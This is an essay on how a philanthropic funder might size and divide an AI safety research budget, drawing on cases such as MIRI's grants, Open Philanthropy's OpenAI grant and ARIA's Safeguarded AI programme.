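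Both grants seem reasonable for the work they support. But Resolution already has its $160 million, and returns within one organisation usually fall as its budget grows. Another $20 million from the example funder would probably add more if it went to approaches Resolution doesn't cover, or to the best Alignment Project teams that have outgrown a small grant.

### Relying on one funder

Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the money that the main funders plan to commit in 2026. It will also be Resolution's only funder at first, although Resolution hopes to find others once it can show results. If Coefficient changed its mind about theory, Resolution could lose all its funding at once, even for projects that were going well.

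Suppose each funder has an independent 5 percent chance of dropping a team in a given year. A team with one funder has a 5 percent chance of losing its whole budget. A team with four equal funders has a 19 percent chance of losing at least one, but when that happens it usually loses only a quarter of its budget. The average loss is the same, but the team with four funders would probably survive.

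FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has spread this risk by drawing on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the organisation's main supporters for 2025. The Alignment Project has more than a dozen backers, including governments, charities and AI companies. OpenAI provides about a fifth of its money, so the programme could continue if OpenAI withdrew.

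Having several funders helps less if they depend on the same fortune, as Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund now partly do. Moskovitz and Tuna also have other priorities. Coefficient and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, have committed $4.5 billion over three years to GiveWell's recommendations, according to Reid (2026) in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. The couple are currently increasing their giving to both AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations, which include malaria programmes, but a change in their finances or views could affect both at the same time.

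New donors may reduce the risk of losing funding less than one would expect from their number, because so many of them will hold AI shares. A team with one donor from OpenAI and another from Anthropic could lose both if AI share prices crashed.

Relying on one funder can also narrow the range of research. Researchers who need Coefficient's money have a reason to propose what its staff already find convincing. If the staff share a mistaken assumption, more than half of the field's money could go to research that depends on it. The example funder can reduce this risk by choosing its own reviewers and by not treating a rejection from Coefficient as evidence that a proposal is bad.

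The funder could also promise a year of emergency funding to teams that lose their main backer. For an organisation that spends $50 million a year, that promise could cost a tenth of the funder's budget. The same $50 million would cover 12 teams that spend $4 million each. But if all 12 depended on Coefficient, they might all need the money in the same year.

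## Judging progress before the payoff arrives

The example funder needs to know whether a team is making progress before promising to fund it for another year. Final results won't help much, because even with 20 well-chosen, independent programmes that each have a 2 percent chance of success, there is a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) that all of them will fail.

Suppose the funder's board suspects that its staff choose badly, and that the bets they give a 2 percent chance of success really have a 0.5 percent chance each. Staff who choose that badly would see 20 failures in a row 90 percent of the time. So if the board starts out undecided, 20 failures should raise its confidence that the staff choose badly from 50 to only 58 percent. To reach ten-to-one odds that they do, the board would need to see about 150 failures in a row, which would cost $3 billion at $20 million each. A success would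 be much stronger evidence, but the board could wait decades for one.

### Early signs of progress

One early sign of progress the board can look for is that a team has turned its idea into a claim that could be false. If the corrigibility team claims that no agent meeting its definition will interfere with its off switch, anyone can look for a counterexample, which they couldn't do if the team only reported that it had "deepened its understanding". A team can game this sign by claiming something testable but trivial, such as a result for an agent with only two possible actions. Having an outside critic choose the test cases makes that harder.

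Completing or refuting a step in a research plan is good evidence of progress. For example, a proof that no agent can satisfy three conditions everyone wanted would save other teams years of work. But a team can divide its plan into easy steps and leave the hard one until last. The number of theorems proved is also a poor measure now that AI can prove so many. The funder should first fund the step most likely to make the whole plan fail.

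Other researchers' use of the work is harder to fake, because it takes up their time. Still, a small group of friends can cite one another, and a funder that pays for workshops on a theory will find people willing to attend. Use is most convincing when it comes from people whom neither the funder nor the team pays, such as an engineer at an AI company who changes a training method because of the work. Such users may take years to appear, and unfashionable work may have none even if it is good.

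It is also encouraging when researchers drop an approach because of what they found. But they might drop it because donors prefer something else, and then claim their findings were the reason. If the team wrote down beforehand which results would make it stop, the funder can check whether it got those results.

An early sign of progress is better evidence that a programme will succeed if hopeless programmes rarely show it. Suppose a programme that will eventually succeed completes its first step 80 percent of the time. If hopeless programmes complete the same step 40 percent of the time, completing it raises a programme's estimated chance of success from 2 percent to only 3.9 percent. If they complete it 5 percent of the time, the estimate rises to about 25 percent.

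### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made an unusually thorough attempt to judge speculative theory early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked mainly on the theory of agents since 2013. Open Philanthropy asked it for five of its best recent results and divided four of them among four technical advisers and eight outside academics. The fifth was unpublished, so only one adviser and one staff member reviewed it. That staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

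The advisers thought the five results together were about what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. More tentatively, Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work it could support. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress, unless they had much more time for discussion. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence about MIRI's progress. But any team could make the same prediction, and a funder that always accepted it would have to stop relying on reviews.

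Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering a two-year grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave something rather than nothing because it doubted its own assessment, and because Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and expected MIRI to do more good in ways that were hard to predict. That expectation is almost impossible to test, because no failed project counts against it.

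Open Philanthropy wrote down what it would probably need to see in two years' time: a stronger case that the theory was relevant, impressive results from a newer research programme on machine learning, or some other new benefit. However, it increased its support after about a year, when *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of the result that had been unpublished in 2016. That result, "logical induction", is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check.

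Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing the advisers' opinions, and it acknowledged that it wouldn't normally make such a grant based on one review. The reviewer's reputation gave the opinion more weight than most. But a dozen people had already read some of MIRI's work, and one enthusiastic review is weaker evidence when that many people have read the work.

Open Philanthropy made two more grants to MIRI, $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, bringing the total for all four to $14.6 million. A committee set the 2020 amount by combining its members' judgments. Together with money left from the previous grant, the 2020 grant covered about 60 percent of the budget that MIRI (2020) expected for the next two years.

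MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that its largest project since 2017 had "largely failed". The project had looked for a new way to build AI systems that would be easier to align than those built with today's training methods. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, didn't know whether the team had executed it badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. A year earlier, MIRI had described steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

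MIRI kept most of this research private by default, which may have been sensible if the work could have helped someone build more capable AI. But outsiders couldn't test the claims or build on the work, so funders lost two of the best early signs of progress and had to rely largely on MIRI's own account.

The 2016 reviewers had judged an older line of research, which MIRI continued, so the failure doesn't prove them right. Their most testable opinion was that the older theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that condition looks much closer to being met, but it's still unknown whether the theory will help.

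MIRI shifted its focus to communications and policy. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt AI development. By late 2025, MIRI was spending about $7.1 million a year and doing only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Nate Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written a bestselling book that warned against building superintelligence.

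Donors had to decide whether to support this new work. MIRI raised $3.4 million towards a $6 million target, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. The book may be the kind of benefit that Open Philanthropy had found hard to predict in 2016. But the early grants were meant mainly to pay for research, so anyone judging them should be careful about crediting them with the book.

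### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Few people could judge MIRI's theorems. People still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy should have funded OpenAI, even though millions have used the company's products.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance with another member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and that working closely with it would be more useful than backing any one line of research.

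Open Philanthropy intended to judge its $30 million grant to OpenAI by asking whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and whether the two organisations' leaders still agreed on the main risks. It planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. It doesn't appear to have published the deeper review. It also hadn't specified how large a change at OpenAI would justify the grant, so even an honest review could have reached almost any conclusion.

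Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI drew criticism before anyone knew its outcome. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the deal mostly gave OpenAI an endorsement as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Later critics added that the money may have helped start a race between AI companies. The $10 million a year was substantial compared with the roughly $32 million OpenAI spent in 2017. Critics also argued that the endorsement encouraged people who cared about safety to take jobs there, and that the board seat gave little lasting control. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

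Defenders reply that OpenAI already existed and could have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps by seeking investors sooner. They believe that Karnofsky made other leaders spend more time on safety and that confidentiality prevents people from describing some of the results. They also point out that for a few days in 2023 it was quite plausible that Altman would not return.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important, which makes both the possible benefits and the possible harms of the grant larger. Judging whether the grant did more good than harm would require knowing how fast OpenAI would have grown without the money and what its board would have done without Karnofsky, and nobody can observe either.

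Open Philanthropy could have narrowed the dispute by having Karnofsky record each year which decisions he had tried to change and what the board did, then sealing the record for ten years to protect OpenAI's confidences. An outsider should also have carried out the final review, because Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships, which helped readers decide how much to trust its judgment but didn't give them an independent assessment.

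### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees of safety in places such as power grids. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks those guarantees.

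The programme had three parts. The first would build tools for describing systems and proving things about them, the second would train specialised AI to use those tools, and the third would apply both to real problems. In April 2025 the third part had nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA divided the AI training into two stages. In the first, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In the second, one organisation would receive £18 million to do the work. Organisations that weren't in the first stage could also apply for the second, and ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) set a deadline of October 1, 2025.

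ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, recalls telling colleagues close to the deadline that he would probably choose nobody. The leading AI models had improved faster than he had expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. A colleague asked why they didn't just stop, and ARIA's chief executive agreed that they should.

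ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It later cancelled the second round of applications in physical systems, though it let existing projects finish, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that one of its hypotheses, that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, had turned out false. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave a second reason in the May 2026 plan in *Safeguarded AI*, which was that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

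This is a good example of changing course in response to evidence. METR's measurements came from outside the programme, and ARIA gave up a large award it had already advertised. But the programme's new goals are easier to meet. By Ammann's narrow definition, it succeeds if it produces credible demonstrations and the tools behind them before it ends. A firewall with a security proof would be a real achievement, but it wouldn't show that proofs can keep very capable AI under control. Anyone judging the programme in 2027 should score it against both the original goals and the new ones.

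### Staged funding

The two-stage design limited ARIA's loss to about £1 million and the applicants' time. The useful information came from outside the first-stage teams, and ARIA benefited because it hadn't yet committed the £18 million when the evidence changed.

A funder usually stages a grant to get an answer from the team itself. The small first grant pays the team to work on a stated question, and the funder makes a larger second grant if the answer is good. The value of the information is how much the funder's expected results improve because it can act on the answer.

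Suppose the corrigibility programme costs $20 million and has a 2 percent chance of a success worth $1.5 billion (far less than in the earlier estimate, to keep the numbers manageable). Funding it all at once has an expected benefit of $30 million, or $10 million after subtracting the cost.

The funder could instead give $2 million for a year and see whether the team can write a definition that withstands outside criticism. Suppose a programme that would eventually succeed has a 90 percent chance of passing this test, and a hopeless one has a 20 percent chance.

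- The chance of passing is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 21.4 percent.
- The expected cost is $2 million + 0.214 × $18 million, or about $5.9 million.
- The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.9 × $1.5 billion = $27 million.
- The net gain is about $21 million.

The information is therefore worth about $11 million. If the programme passes the test, its chance of success is 8.4 percent, so the second grant is a much better bet than the original $20 million. The next table shows how the result depends on the test.

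| Plan | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20M at once | $20M | $30M | $10M |
| $2M, then $18M after a pass | $5.9M | $27M | $21.1M |
| The same, but hopeless programmes pass 80% of the time | $16.4M | $27M | $10.6M |
| $16M before the test, then $4M after a pass | $16.9M | $27M | $10.1M |

In the last row, the test is as accurate as before, but it comes so late that the funder has little money left to save. Theoretical research often has this problem. The decisive test of a corrigibility theory may be whether it holds for AI more capable than people, and nobody can run that test until such AI exists. The funder can stage the grant around an earlier question, such as whether the theory's definition of corrigibility survives criticism, but a good answer will prove much less than the decisive test would.

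Staging can also do harm when success is extremely valuable, because the test stops one in ten of the programmes that would have succeeded. In this example, funding everything at once is better if success is worth more than about $7 billion and the money saved by staging would otherwise sit idle. Staging is still better if the funder could spend that money on other programmes that are nearly as good. A funder with plenty of money and few good proposals should therefore keep funding a team after an unclear test result, and stop only after a clearly bad one.

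Some projects, such as an organisation that needs 60 researchers and a secure data centre, can't usefully start small. When a project can start with a small grant, the funder should decide on the second grant well before the first runs out, so that the team doesn't lose people in a funding gap.

### What to write down

A commenter on the forum post *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked which of its past projects MIRI considered justifiable failures, given what it knew at the time. Any funder of long shots should ask this, but people don't reliably remember what they knew ten years ago. The example funder should therefore write down what it knows before it pays the first dollar. The record for the first stage of the corrigibility grant might look like this.

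| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Chance and value of success | 2% chance; success is worth $1.5 billion |
| What happens without the grant | Three of the five theorists would probably leave AI safety |
| A dated prediction | 21% chance that the definition survives outside critics by December 2027 |
| Reason to stop | The definition still allows an agent to talk people out of using the off switch |
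| Assumption about the world | AI won't be able to write good definitions by itself before 2029 |
| Possible harm | The theory helps companies release more powerful agents sooner |
| Strongest objection | A reviewer who scored it 4 thinks real models won't resemble the theory's agents |
| Personal ties | The grantmaker once worked with the lead theorist |
| Final review | An outsider will write it by June 2028, and the funder will publish it |

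The record of what would happen without the grant would have helped most in the OpenAI case, and the assumption about the world let ARIA stop quickly. When a team changes its plan, the funder should keep the original version and add the new one beside it, with the date and the reason. Otherwise, a team that misses one target can replace it with another and appear never to have failed.

Dated predictions also let the board check its staff's judgment much sooner than payoffs would. Suppose the staff make five predictions for each of 20 grants and give each prediction a 60 percent chance. If they judge well and the predictions are independent, about 60 of the 100 should come true, and the number will nearly always fall between 50 and 70. If only 40 come true, the board will know within two years that the staff are too optimistic. Someone else should choose some of the questions, because staff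 who want a good record can pick easy ones.

A grantmaker who predicts next year's milestones well could still be wrong about the 2 percent figure, because forecasting a breakthrough is a different task. But if they can't predict whether a team will finish a definition by December, their forecasts of whether the theory will eventually reduce the risk from AI deserve less trust.

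## A $500 million budget worked through

The example funder can't wait for its staff to build a forecasting record before it sets a budget. It has to start from guesses and write them down so that it can correct them later. The budget below makes these assumptions:

- All $500 million is for AI safety, and money left over when advanced AI arrives is worth nothing. Savings earn 5 percent a year after inflation.
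- Advanced AI has the same chance of arriving every year. In the short case, the median is five years away and making AI safe is hard. In the long case, the median is around 2040 and the difficulty is medium.
- Near-term work takes a year to become useful. Speculative work takes either three years or ten.
- A dollar does the same expected good in all three groups if the research is ready in time.
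- There are 54 capable teams with room for more money: 24 doing near-term work, 20 doing three-year work and ten doing ten-year work.
- People are scarcer than money, so the funder sets aside a fifth of each year's spending for training, senior hires and grantmaking.

The team counts are the weakest of these guesses. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it didn't fund, which suggests that a few dozen such teams exist, but most of them probably wanted less money than this budget would give them.

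### First-year spending

At the rates Cook and Corlouer found for these cases, the funder would spend $175 million (35 percent) or $60 million (12 percent) in the first year. But they modelled all funders as one, so a single funder has to adjust these rates.

Entering $500 million as the model's starting capital would give the wrong answer, because the example funder isn't alone and others have already paid for a lot of research. When Cook and Corlouer cut their starting capital from $4 billion to $400 million, the best schedule saved more at first, because a funder with so little money couldn't yet afford enough research to make much difference.

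It makes more sense to ask whether the whole field is spending too slowly. The main funders expected to commit roughly $1.85 billion in 2026. That would match the short case's rate of 35 percent a year if donors intended $5.3 billion in total for AI safety, or the long case's rate of 12 percent if they intended $15.4 billion. Nobody knows the actual total. If it is $10 billion, the field is spending 18.5 percent a year, which is too slow for the short case and too fast for the long one. The example funder should then spend more than $175 million in the short case, if it can find enough good teams, and less than $60 million in the long case.

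Expected donations are a reason to spend sooner in both cases. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) projects roughly $40 billion a year in donations. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the field's spending would about double, and under the logarithmic rule the next dollar would do half as much good. Returns decline similarly in Cook and Corlouer's model, where adding $400 million to their $4 billion raised the measure of success from 31.7 to 33.2 percent, but each extra dollar between $6 billion and $40 billion achieved only about a fifth as much. In the long case, the expected donations roughly offset the reason to slow down, so $60 million is still reasonable.

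About half of the spending in the model goes to influencing how AI is developed, through work such as policy and relationships with AI companies. The example funder doesn't have to copy that split, because only the split across the whole field matters. This budget assumes that other donors pay for most of the influence work. If they don't, only about $88 million of the $175 million should go to research.

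The funder can also pay for work that some other donors can't. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation, because evaluators need to be credibly independent of the companies they test. A foundation without ties to AI companies should give independent evaluators some priority in its near-term grants.

### Dividing the money

After the fifth for people and grantmaking, $140 million is left for research in the short case and $48 million in the long case. The funder can weight each group of teams like this:

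weight = chance of finishing in time × number of capable teams

If the value of each group is its weight times the logarithm of its funding, the best split is proportional to the weights. In the short case, the weights are 24 × 0.87 = 20.9 for near-term work, 20 × 0.66 = 13.2 for three-year work and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 for ten-year work.

| Use of the money | Chance of finishing, short case | First year, short case | Chance of finishing, long case | First year, long case |
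|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term work | 87% | $80M | 95% | $24M |
| Three-year speculative work | 66% | $50M | 86% | $18M |
| Ten-year speculative work | 25% | $10M | 61% | $6M |
| People and grantmaking | – | $35M | – | $12M |
| Total | | $175M | | $60M |

Speculative research gets $60 million in the short case and $24 million in the long case. Ten-year theory gets more dollars in the short case only because the funder is spending everything faster. Its share of the total is 6 percent in the short case and 10 percent in the long case.

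A funder that thinks the two cases are equally likely could start between them, at about $118 million, and revise the figure every year.

### The grants

In the short case, the research money could pay for these grants.

| Group | Number | First-year size | Form and length | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 24 | $3.3M | Project grants for one year | Staff check the agreed outputs |
| Three-year | 20 | $2.5M | Project grants for one year, then two more years for the best ten | Outside critics test a claim that each team stated in advance |
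| Ten-year | 25 | $400,000 | Person grants for five years, plus a wind-down year if not renewed | A lenient review after the third year |

The sizes are averages, and some useful projects need far less. Manifund describes a January 2024 grant of $190,000 that paid consultants to help write 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. The questions became a standard test of whether researchers have removed such knowledge from a model.

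The 25 theorists would work in ten teams, which together with the 20 three-year teams makes 30 speculative teams. The funder should spread these over five approaches that depend on different assumptions. Reviewers would estimate each proposal's chance of success and the value of success separately, and someone with no ties to the applicants would make the final decision. The ten three-year teams that don't continue would get six months of funding to try something else or find another funder.

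Many of the three-year teams would be new organisations, and the funder shouldn't be their only backer. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders for AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, the programme offers $200,000 to $2 million to get started and $2 million to $20 million for the next stage, and can offer $200 million or more to organisations ready to grow. The example funder could co-fund some of these organisations if its own reviewers also liked them.

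In the long case, the funder would make fewer grants so that each team gets enough to be useful. It would fund eight near-term teams at $3 million each, nine three-year teams at $2 million each and 15 theorists at $400,000 each.

### Training, senior hires and grantmakers

The $35 million for people in the short case could pay for 30 senior researchers at $600,000 a year ($18 million), 50 trainees at $200,000 each ($10 million), and grantmakers and outside reviewers ($7 million). If each senior researcher can supervise four people, the trainees would have more than enough supervisors. The senior researchers would need contracts of at least three years, since few people would leave a secure job for one year of pay.

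Luke Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move about $30 million in the first year, and at that rate the funder needs six. He also said in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that some general grantmaking jobs suit people straight out of university, as long as there are enough experienced managers. The funder could hire two experienced grantmakers and four junior ones. It could leave grants for trainees to BlueDot, which took over Coefficient's funding for career changes in September 2026.

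Training is worth more in the long case. Suppose a trainee becomes useful after two years and then works until advanced AI arrives. The trainee would average about 5.5 useful years if the median arrival time is five years, and 18 if it is 14 years. So in the long case, the funder could spend half of the $12 million for people on 30 trainees, $4.2 million on seven senior researchers, and $1.8 million on two grantmakers and their reviewers. It could also reasonably raise the share for people above a fifth.

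### Later years and the reserve

Spending 35 percent of the remaining capital every year shrinks the annual budget quickly. The funder would have $175 million to spend in the first year, about $119 million in the second and $82 million in the third. If the funder promised every first-year grantee the same amount each year for three years, it would owe $525 million and have essentially nothing left for anyone else.

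This is why the near-term grants last only a year and half of the three-year teams stop early. The second year's bill would be about $66 million: $25 million for the ten continuing teams, $12.5 million for the teams that are stopping, $10 million for the theorists and $18 million for the senior researchers. That leaves $53 million for new grants, more training and grantmaking.

After the first year's payments, the funder would still have $325 million, including about $139 million it had already promised. It could use part of the other $186 million to buy research from AI systems once they are good enough. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, 2026) discusses why spending philanthropic money on AI labour could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The funder would have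 to arrange access to the models and computing power beforehand, since it might have only months to spend the money.

The reserve would also help if AI companies lost most of their value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely they are to lose 80 percent of it within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything.

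Saving an extra dollar was worthwhile if the chance of a 60 percent crash was above 31 percent. For an 80 percent crash, the same calculation gives a threshold of 14 percent. A guess of 10 percent or a little more is too close to that threshold to justify cutting the first year's grants. Another commenter suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash, which would raise the threshold. The funder should still keep its reserve out of AI shares.

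### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the short case and changes one assumption in each row.

| Assumption changed | First-year spending | Speculative research |
|---|---|---|
| None | $175M | $60M |
| The median arrival is 14 years away, and safety is still hard | $40M | $16M |
| Half as many speculative teams are capable, and none can use more money | $145M | $30M |
| All speculative teams depend on one assumption | $147M | $32M |
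| The funder dreads grants that achieve nothing | $175M | $21M |
| The best spending rate is 5 percent | $25M | $9M |

Timelines matter more than labour supply, correlation or attitude to risk. With a longer median timeline, the best spending rate for a hard problem falls from 35 to 8 percent, which cuts total spending by more than three-quarters. The long case has a total of $60 million, rather than the $40 million that an 8 percent rate would give, because it also assumes that safety is easier.

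If only half as many teams are capable of speculative work and few new people can do it, higher pay won't fix the shortage. The funder should save the other $30 million or spend it on training.

Correlation between teams reduces the number worth funding. On the odds used earlier for thirty programmes, if all 30 speculative teams depend on the same assumption, the sixteenth team raises the chance of at least one success about as much as the thirtieth did when the teams were spread over five assumptions. In that case, the funder should stop at 16 teams and keep the remaining $28 million for approaches that don't share the assumption.

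Attitude to risk changes which grants a funder makes but not how much it spends. Suppose a near-term grant has a 90 percent chance of success and a speculative one has 5 percent. For both to do the same expected good, a speculative success must be worth 18 times as much as a near-term one. A funder that values each outcome at the square root of its worth would count the speculative success as only about four times as valuable, and would move most of the speculative money to near-term work. But judging each grant separately exaggerates the risk. With 30 teams spread over five assumptions, the chance of at least one success is about 74 percent.

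The choice of spending model matters more than timelines. The 5 percent in the last row is the highest rate in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which assumes that money left over after advanced AI arrives has value. The example funder places no value on leftover money, but the range from $25 million to $175 million is still a good reason not to treat either figure as precise. If the funder's board members disagree about the total, they should first check whether they disagree about when AI will arrive or about what leftover money would be worth.

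### Signs that the budget is too large or too small

The clearest sign of overspending is that pay rises but the amount of research doesn't. For example, senior salaries at the funder's grantees might rise by 20 percent in a year while the number of senior researchers in the whole field grows by only 4 percent. The funder would then do better to save the money or train people.

Two other warning signs are grantees hiring mostly from other safety organisations, and grantees holding large bank balances without saving for a known cost such as a computing contract. The funder should compare its weakest new grants with the best proposals it rejected the year before. If the new grants are worse, it has lowered its standards to spend the money.

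The budget is too small if the funder turns away strong teams that could start at once. The funder should count only teams that careful reviewers have endorsed and that already have candidates and a supervisor. If it turns away eight such teams in a year, each asking for $2.5 million, it should add about $20 million. It should also ask whether theorists are choosing short problems because nobody will pay them for more than a year, and whether good candidates are turning jobs down because of the pay.

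A funder can be slow to decide on grants because it lacks staff rather than money. Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on two of its AI safety calls in summer 2026, but Manifund found no announced winners by November 1. A funder with delays like these should check whether it needs more reviewers before it increases its budget, because more money could attract more applications and make the delays longer.

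The funder should look for these signs in each group separately, because it can spend too much on one group and too little on another. If pay for evaluators is rising fast and three good theory teams have no money, it should move money from near-term to speculative work and keep the total the same. Any cuts should come from new grants, since breaking a five-year commitment to a theorist in the second year would make other theorists reluctant to start long projects.
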